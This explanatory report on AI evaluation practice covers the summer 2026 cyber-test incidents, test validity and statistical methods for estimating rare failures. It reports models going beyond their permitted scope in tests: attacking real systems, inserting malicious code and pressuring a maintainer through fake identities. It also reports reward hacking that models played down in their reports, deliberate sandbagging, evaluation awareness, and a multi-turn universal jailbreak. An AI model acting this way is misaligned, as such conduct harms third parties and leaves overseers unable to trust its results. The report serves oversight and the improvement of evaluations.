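AISI also reported an incident on 4 August, but it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

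In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The model also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The tests also affected each other when GPT-5.6 Sol found and used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

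AISI had not told the models what they were allowed to do on the internet. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agent to have no solution within the rules. These mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had the right instructions. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and a general security alert detected it on 28 July. AISI then contained it within about an hour.

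Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, far above Irregular's rate of less than 1 in 10,000. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that a test's design can greatly affect how dangerous the test is.

### What Anthropic's search missed

For its July report, Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found more runs with internet access that the search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The earliest incident in the July report was from April.

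Anthropic had searched the tests it thought had internet access, but the incidents had happened because it was wrong about which tests had access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported in September that this search had found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

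Checking whether a search finds the known cases again is a good way to test it, although four cases are a small sample. The second stage could not catch any incident that the initial scan missed, and the reviewer was one of Anthropic's own models. METR's investigation is a further check because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Preparing material for an outsider had already exposed the gap in the first search.

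Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When Anthropic edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model to notice that a test has gone wrong and stop.

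### Precautions when testing resumed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, AISI ended its runs on 28 July, and Irregular paused the affected evaluations. By 31 August Anthropic had resumed outside cyber testing and had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Evaluators block internet access by default and check the block before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, they work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.
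- Before the test, they have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- They confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot finish a task is more likely to look for another way outside the rules.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and it states limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model may conclude that whatever it can reach must be simulated.
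- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run, and it ends the run and alerts a person if the model leaves the permitted scope.

AISI has adopted similar rules. It now requires a reason for granting internet access, checks that its tasks are solvable and is introducing live monitoring. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation, OpenAI requires monitoring of the model's reasoning. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

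Hacking tests are hard to monitor because, as Irregular points out, even legitimate actions look like an attack. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's statement that the environment was simulated. Monitors that also check what a model does and where its traffic goes are less likely to make this mistake.

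The precautions also make tests less realistic and take time. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate how much a model could help them. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results. A developer that asks evaluators to test the sandbox thoroughly should therefore give them access earlier, or the extra safety work will leave less time for the evaluation.

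By October, AISI had done extensive work on its sandboxes, monitoring and security (AISI, 2026). According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic had meanwhile released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The timing alone does not show that the incident was the reason Anthropic did so.

### Dangerous knowledge

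A successful test can produce information that would help an attacker. During the July breach and the review that followed, OpenAI's models found several previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and OpenAI reported them to that company. Until a vendor fixes such a flaw, an attacker could use the test transcript to exploit it. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous is worse, because no vendor can fix the problem. Before a test, evaluators can decide who may read the transcripts, how long to keep them and whom to tell about a dangerous finding.

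Harder tests may require evaluators to acquire dangerous knowledge. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested letting its model find new flaws on the open internet instead, which would recreate the danger that new precautions are meant to prevent.

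### Distress to testers

Some tests require people to read descriptions of child abuse, torture or suicide, or to look at violent images. Social media companies have long faced this problem with the moderators who review users' posts. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Red-teamers may see less of this material than full-time moderators, but they also have to invent harmful requests and may spend hours playing an abuser.

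An organiser can tell testers what they will see before they agree to take part, let them refuse a subject without losing pay, and limit how long they work on the worst material. Software can blur images, and an AI grader can sort answers so that testers read only the doubtful ones. Counselling is more useful if testers can get it without asking their manager and it continues after a short contract ends.

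### Theft from evaluators

Evaluators are attractive targets for attackers because they may hold unpublished results, trade secrets and keys to models without safeguards. METR (2026) considers the two attacks it disclosed in August near-misses.

In March a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app switched off its login check, and an attacker stole a key to publicly available models. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. It also got the credits free, so it had no bill to watch, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

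In May, attackers who seemed to want access to advanced models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished test data accessible. The database behind the viewer should have held only non-sensitive data, but someone had included sensitive model data by mistake. METR took the faulty part of the viewer offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually reported the bug and received a bounty. The attackers had probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

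METR now reviews the security of researchers' apps before the apps go public, sets spending alerts on keys where it can, and keeps its public services separate from its internal systems. It has also hired a head of security. Smaller evaluators may not be able to afford one, but they can avoid holding keys and data they no longer need.

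## How to tell whether a test result is valid

A test can lead people to the wrong conclusion about a model. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. For example, a developer might claim that its model gives safe medical advice because it passed a medical exam. The exam shows that the model can answer clearly written questions, but the developer would need other evidence that it gives safe advice to patients who describe their symptoms badly or leave something out.

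### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends different tests for three kinds of claim. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should give it the best tools, instructions and budget that a capable user could reasonably provide. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest attacker the safeguards have to stop, including the attacker's software and budget. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and choose in advance the harness (the tools, prompts, memory and control code through which a model works).

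A result can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another. Suppose two models attempt 100 hacking tasks with the same basic tools, and one solves 30 while the other solves 20. The first model is probably better under those conditions. But it may solve far more with better tools, so the test does not show that it is too weak to be dangerous.

The playbook leaves open how outsiders should run what IAPS calls propensity evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, such as whether it lies or resists being switched off. These tests are especially vulnerable to a model that recognises it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

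### How the harness and the budget change a score

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when its harness used compaction, which preserves important information during long runs. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

The number of tokens a model is allowed to use also affects its score. When AISI raised the limit on one of its network tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the higher limit, so AISI had not found the models' maximum performance. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound. The 59% is the largest gain AISI saw, so readers can't use it to correct other scores.

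A bigger budget also costs an attacker more, so OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in 20, a success costs about $1,000 on average. A criminal who expects to steal $1 million may be willing to pay that, even with a success rate of only 5%.

Evaluators can underestimate attacks on safeguards in the same way. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. It used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak and kept it in place over many turns. The attack worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. A tester who typed single prompts could have missed how much help an attacker would get over a long task. But evaluators can also overstate the danger if they assume an attacker has more resources than a real one would.

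According to OpenAI, it then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final ones because the version it received had a configuration problem. AISI's result is therefore strong evidence about the safeguards it attacked but much weaker evidence about those in the released model.

OpenAI asks evaluators to test its models' abilities with Codex at least once, since customers use it. It also offers Codex's open-source version as an example of a shared harness for comparing coding agents. Using Codex for comparisons is riskier, because a harness that OpenAI developed may suit its own models better than a competitor's. An evaluator could repeat the comparison with another harness to see whether the ranking changes.

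### What makes a score too high or too low

A model can get credit for work it did not do by exploiting a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing a task's expected answer. In another task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. A model's own summary may not disclose reward hacking. In a separate AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol often described its strategy as cheating in its reasoning but played this down or omitted it in its reports to the user (OpenAI).

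Leaked answers also inflate scores. A model may have seen the questions in training or find them online during the test. New or private questions reduce this risk. For older questions, evaluators can check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before starting to solve it.

Refusals usually lower a score. If a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 35 of the others, it has solved 35% of all the tasks but 50% of those it attempted. Neither figure reliably measures its ability, because the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. Evaluators should report how many tasks the model refused, or test a version that does not refuse.

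Broken tasks can make a model's score too low or too high. A missing file makes a task impossible, and an unfair scorer may require a detail that isn't in the instructions. But a task can also be too easy if someone has left the answer in the project's history.

A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. IAPS describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. An evaluator who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry.

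### How cheating changed METR's estimates

METR measures the difficulty of the tasks that a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A model with a six-hour horizon may finish a six-hour task much faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

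METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and when METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both calculations used the same test runs, so more than half of the first estimate depended on a decision about scoring. METR uses keyword searches, AI models and people to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review, but any shortcut that all of these checks miss still counts as a success.

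With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice mattered so much that METR did not consider any of its estimates robust:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This avoids crediting a model for work it did not do, but it may underestimate a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. Excluding cheating attempts instead removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR also warns that it cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks.

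METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR based this conclusion on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, so it was less independent than a conclusion based on METR's own measurement would have been.

Tests can also become too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, along with background on trends and earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. METR disclosed this, and also that Anthropic had an opportunity to edit the summary, so readers can treat the assessment mostly as a review of the developer's evidence. In November, Kinniment, Shetty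 and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while it ran. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that an AI model could do something similar if it can tell tests from real use. Like the cars, the model could do this without being conscious or having desires.

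Passing a safety test is little evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means that it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant does this in 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested, then after the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant recognises every test and behaves well, it passes as easily as a safe one, and the chance that it is misaligned is still 50%.

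Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows how this complicates a real result. The model learned from the test materials that a high score might lead to its release being blocked or to training that removes the ability being tested. This gave it a reason to score below 50%, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It also scored 100% on two other tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo Research had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

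Apollo Research also read the model's reasoning traces. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested in 52% of the samples with the incentive to underperform, and in 0% of those without it. In some traces, the model named sandbagging or deception as the subject of the test. The incentive that the test required therefore also made the model suspicious.

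The model may have answered honestly because it would always do so, or because it realised that evaluators were checking its honesty. The test cannot separate these explanations, so it is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it believed the threat. The other 48% of samples are more reassuring, because nearly all of those answers must have been correct too. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. IAPS reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%, so awareness had become more common and harder to detect.

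Later measurements do not show a simple trend. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in May 2026 Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. In July, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware, or might be equally aware but show it less. These figures are hard to compare between reports. OpenAI's earlier document on GPT-5.5 gave 22.1% for the version Apollo tested, which perhaps differs from the 43% figure because the tests, the version or the threshold differed.

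Anthropic looks for awareness of testing in a model's text and has an investigator examine the model's internal workings. An AI judge scores whether that awareness influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but complains that Anthropic barely estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. That is a serious gap, because a model with a 43% rate could behave much better in tests, or it could make slightly different choices that don't matter for safety.

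Knowing it is being tested can even make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol also completely misunderstood the purpose of one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests in about 70% of samples.

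Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference to the success rate. Telling them its purpose changed the rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. Outside evaluators could run the same experiment and publish how much the results changed. They would still need the developer's help to compare tests with real use, and white-box access to look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention.

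Less misconduct in a test does not always mean that a model has improved. METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour and would probably have noticed something worse. If a later model showed far less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. To tell whether the model has improved, evaluators can look for other evidence, such as whether it behaves the same way when it misunderstands the test.

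### One alarming answer

People can also exaggerate a danger by publishing one striking answer. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce part of a transcript in which Claude 3.7 read that a high biology score would prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then guessed that this might be a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones. Someone could present this as sabotage by publishing only the first half, or as honesty by publishing only the final answers.

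A single example can prove that a failure is possible, which may be enough reason to fix it. To judge how common it is, a reader needs the number of attempts and a baseline, such as an earlier model's result on the same task. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of Apollo Research's samples. That rate would be worrying by itself, but it was also higher than the rates for the earlier models GPT-5.4 (7%) and GPT-5.3 Codex (10%). For dangerous information, the baseline might be what the same person could find with a search engine.

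Someone other than the tester who found it should judge whether an answer is dangerous, ideally without knowing which model produced it. A tester who has spent a week looking for a dangerous answer may want to believe they have found one, and an employee of the developer may want to believe that it is harmless.

The test conditions also matter. Anthropic's figure of nine bad runs in 43 for Mythos 5 comes from AISI's hacking test with the usual safeguards off, so it does not mean that a fifth of ordinary conversations with a released model would go badly.

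### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Researchers can calculate several success rates from the same attacks. In Gray Swan's contest in spring 2025, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The published rates for direct and indirect attacks were both higher, with 27% for indirect attacks, so they presumably do not count individual attempts. Every model failed at least once, which gives a rate of 100%. A headline could fairly use any of these three figures if it explained what the figure measured.

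The measured success rate of an attack can depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If an attack has a 5% chance of working each time and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one success. A study that allows one try and a study that allows 20 could therefore report very different success rates for equally secure models.

A test result also depends on the safeguards. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and measured how many hacking tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved with it. When OpenAI turned off the system that blocks dangerous answers, the model solved 83.0%, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak, so the attack had not made the model less capable. In OpenAI's first round of internal testing, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after the company added more protections. The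 0% result shows that OpenAI stopped an attack it had already studied, but a new attack might still work.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack. One may count any forbidden sentence, while another may require instructions that would work. Even when two studies use the same definition, their judges may apply it differently. Comparing models within a study is safer than comparing them between studies, unless the attacks, number of tries, safeguards and judging all match.

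### Access is not evidence

In September 2026, after leading companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. Access lets evaluators collect evidence, but they still need a test that fits the claim they are checking. If an evaluator spent months inside a company and read every document, but then ran a test that the model had seen in training, the access would not make the result more reliable.

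Comparisons between models can mislead when evaluators have more access to one model than to another. AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not that of the earlier models it used for comparison. It therefore warned readers to be cautious about comparisons based on reasoning traces, since the newer model might look worse only because AISI could see more of its reasoning.

A test result is also weaker evidence if outsiders cannot check it. Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?* that the most important findings about leading AI models are the hardest to verify, and that nobody outside the labs could have discovered the escapes from their test environments in the summer of 2026. The second claim goes slightly too far, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems before OpenAI connected it to a test. But Hugging Face could not have reconstructed the test from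 its own records, and readers of most evaluation reports have even less information.

### What a test report must state

The playbook lists most of the details readers need to judge a result. The list below adds the counts, baselines and editing rights that matter in the cases above. Evaluators may have to withhold some details for security, but they can say which ones they withheld.

- The report states the claim that the test was designed to support, what the tasks involve and how closely they resemble the real situation.
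- It identifies the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and harness, and which safeguards were on.
- It gives the limits on tokens, time and attempts, the cost, and whether performance was still improving when the model reached those limits.
- It explains how the evaluators tried to bring out the model's best performance or, in a test of safeguards, what kind of attacker they imitated.
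- It defines success, says who or what judged it, and gives the number of attempts and successes with a suitable baseline.
- It describes the checks for cheating, leaked answers, refusals, broken tasks, sandbagging and evaluation awareness. If the evaluators found any, it says how many cases there were and gives the score with and without them.
- It separates what the evaluators measured from what the developer told them, and says who could edit or block the text.

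## How to estimate the flaws that testing missed

Even a valid test covers only a sample of what a model will do after release. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people now use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards. Evaluators can work out how common an unseen flaw could be, and sometimes roughly how many flaws remain, without being able to describe them.

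### The chance of seeing a flaw

Suppose a flaw appears in a share p of conversations. The probability that it doesn't appear in one random conversation is 1 − p, so the probability that it doesn't appear in any of n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a flaw appears on average once in 10,000 conversations, 10,000 tests have only about a 63% chance of finding it, because some sets of 10,000 conversations will contain it two or three times and others not at all. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 tests.

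| How often the flaw appears | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests | In 10,000 tests | In 100,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | About 300,000 |

At 10 million conversations a day, the rarest of these flaws would appear about 100 times a day, but an evaluator who ran 10,000 tests would probably miss it.

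### What a clean result shows

After a test with no failures, an evaluator can use the formula to work out how common the flaw could still be. The usual approach is to find the failure rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI testing.

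If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At 10 million uses a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, because 0.1% is an upper limit, not an estimate.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 3,000 of them provide less information than 3,000 unrelated prompts. Kaur describes a standard, approximate correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly their results agree. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to only about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.34%.

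The tests also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. A clean result on such a benchmark does not set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary conversations. Nor does a clean result from a model that behaves better because it recognises a test. The judge also has to notice failures, and if it misses half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

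### Why the limit does not apply to attackers

The rule of three applies to people who, in effect, draw their prompts at random, whereas attackers search for a prompt that works. A prompt that one user in a billion would type hardly affects the average failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Even a small search through rewordings of a question can reveal a much higher risk of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had an AI model reword harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. They estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the most effective rewording, the chance was 19%.

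Attackers can also try the same attack many times. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, and a 95% chance in 300. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they collected 10,000 varied answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

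Attempts are rarely independent, although the formula assumes they are. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than it predicts, and one whom the developer bans after ten attempts will do worse. Even so, a low success rate per attempt doesn't make a model secure, as every model's failure in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest showed.

The same problem makes it hard to interpret a red team's failure to break a model. If an expert makes 100 attempts and adapts each one to the last, Kaur counts one trial, not 100. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the expert would succeed against dangerous models and against acceptable ones. Suppose the expert would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the expert fails, the odds that this model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the expert would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models,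 a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators can measure the success rate against dangerous models by having the team attack a model that they know has the flaw. Kaur says that developers often have such models but almost never report the result.

### Estimating the total from overlap

When two teams test the same model separately, the overlap between their findings indicates how many flaws both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many animals in the next catch are marked.

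Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If those 40 are typical, the second team also found about 30% of all the flaws. The total is therefore about 30 / 0.3 = 100, or equivalently 40 × 30 / 12. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so they missed about 42.

These numbers are small, so the estimate is rough. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small counts, gives (40 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1, or about 97 flaws in total. A standard 95% interval runs from about 65 to 129, so the teams may have missed as few as 7 flaws or as many as 71.

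The interval is only valid if the teams' findings are independent. If both teams start with the same published jailbreaks, they will find many of the same flaws, and the large overlap will make it seem that few remain. The estimate can be too low even if the teams never share ideas, because some flaws are easier to find than others. For example, a model might have 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. If each team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each finds 35 flaws, and on average about 18.5 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 66 instead of 100, which implies that the teams missed about 15 flaws when they missed more than three times as many.

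Other mistakes push the estimate up. Teams that specialise in different subjects will find few of the same flaws, even if together they find nearly all of them. False reports also raise the estimate, because the other team is unlikely to report the same false flaw. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which tests the method on a mathematical proof, shows that if one list is complete and half the entries on the other are wrong, the estimate is twice the true total. An organiser should check every report before counting it, and decide in advance when two reports describe the same flaw.

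Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect the same document, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software work does not fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Two red teams are therefore too few for a reliable estimate, though they can illustrate the method.

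A recent use of the method on AI agents shows why the sources should differ. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used overlapping records to estimate how many actions an agent had taken, including those missing from every record. With two activity logs that often failed together, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the agent had changed raised that to 269. In other experiments, the estimate was usually wrong when some kinds of action were more likely than others to go unrecorded, and the output gave no sign of the error. Red teams with different methods and backgrounds should likewise produce a better estimate than several copies of the same team, but the estimate still can't cover flaws that none of the teams could have found.

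### Predicting rare failures from small tests

Even a test with no failures can show how close the model came to failing. A question with a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer and one with a 1-in-a-billion chance will both usually look safe after one try. But if evaluators can measure these chances, they can use the highest ones to predict the risk of dangerous answers when many more people ask questions.

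In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to estimate the flaws that testing missed. They converted each question's probability p of a forbidden answer into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that scored higher. The top scores lay close to a straight line, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of questions. Evaluators can also use the predicted probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one failure across n different questions, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

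The researchers used only 900 questions about dangerous substances to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000. 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A tenfold error is large when deciding whether to release a model, but an evaluator who saw only 900 refusals would have had no forecast at all. The method assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release and will not adapt to the model's answers, so it doesn't predict what a determined attacker could do.

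That first assumption can fail even without an attacker. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) showed that random noise tends to make these forecasts slightly too high, but that they can be far too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of question. On real prompts that a dataset had labelled toxic, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. Evaluators who use the method should therefore look for kinds of questions that their test set lacks, as well as adding more of the kinds it already has.

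Other methods estimate how often a model fails on a particular prompt by making the failure more common, measuring its rate, and using that to calculate the original model's rate. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, they counted that answer as a thousandth of a failure. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing requires, and could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

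Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a model with a less safe version of itself. They measured how often several blends complied with a harmful request, then extended the trend to estimate how often the original model would. A reader pointed out that if the less safe version insults users with one word and the original usually uses another, the blends will show only the first word becoming rarer, so the forecast will miss most of the original model's insults.

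*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) combined both ideas. The researchers compared a model before and after safety training, then exaggerated the difference in reverse until failures were common. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled answers, while direct measurement could take hundreds of thousands. But the researchers tested small models, and outside evaluators would need both versions of the model and its word probabilities, which developers rarely share. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second model by focusing more of the testing on half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure,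 but it still requires access to the model's internal activity.

OpenAI replays real conversations to predict failures in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, removed the later turns and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misconduct. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low and was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something.

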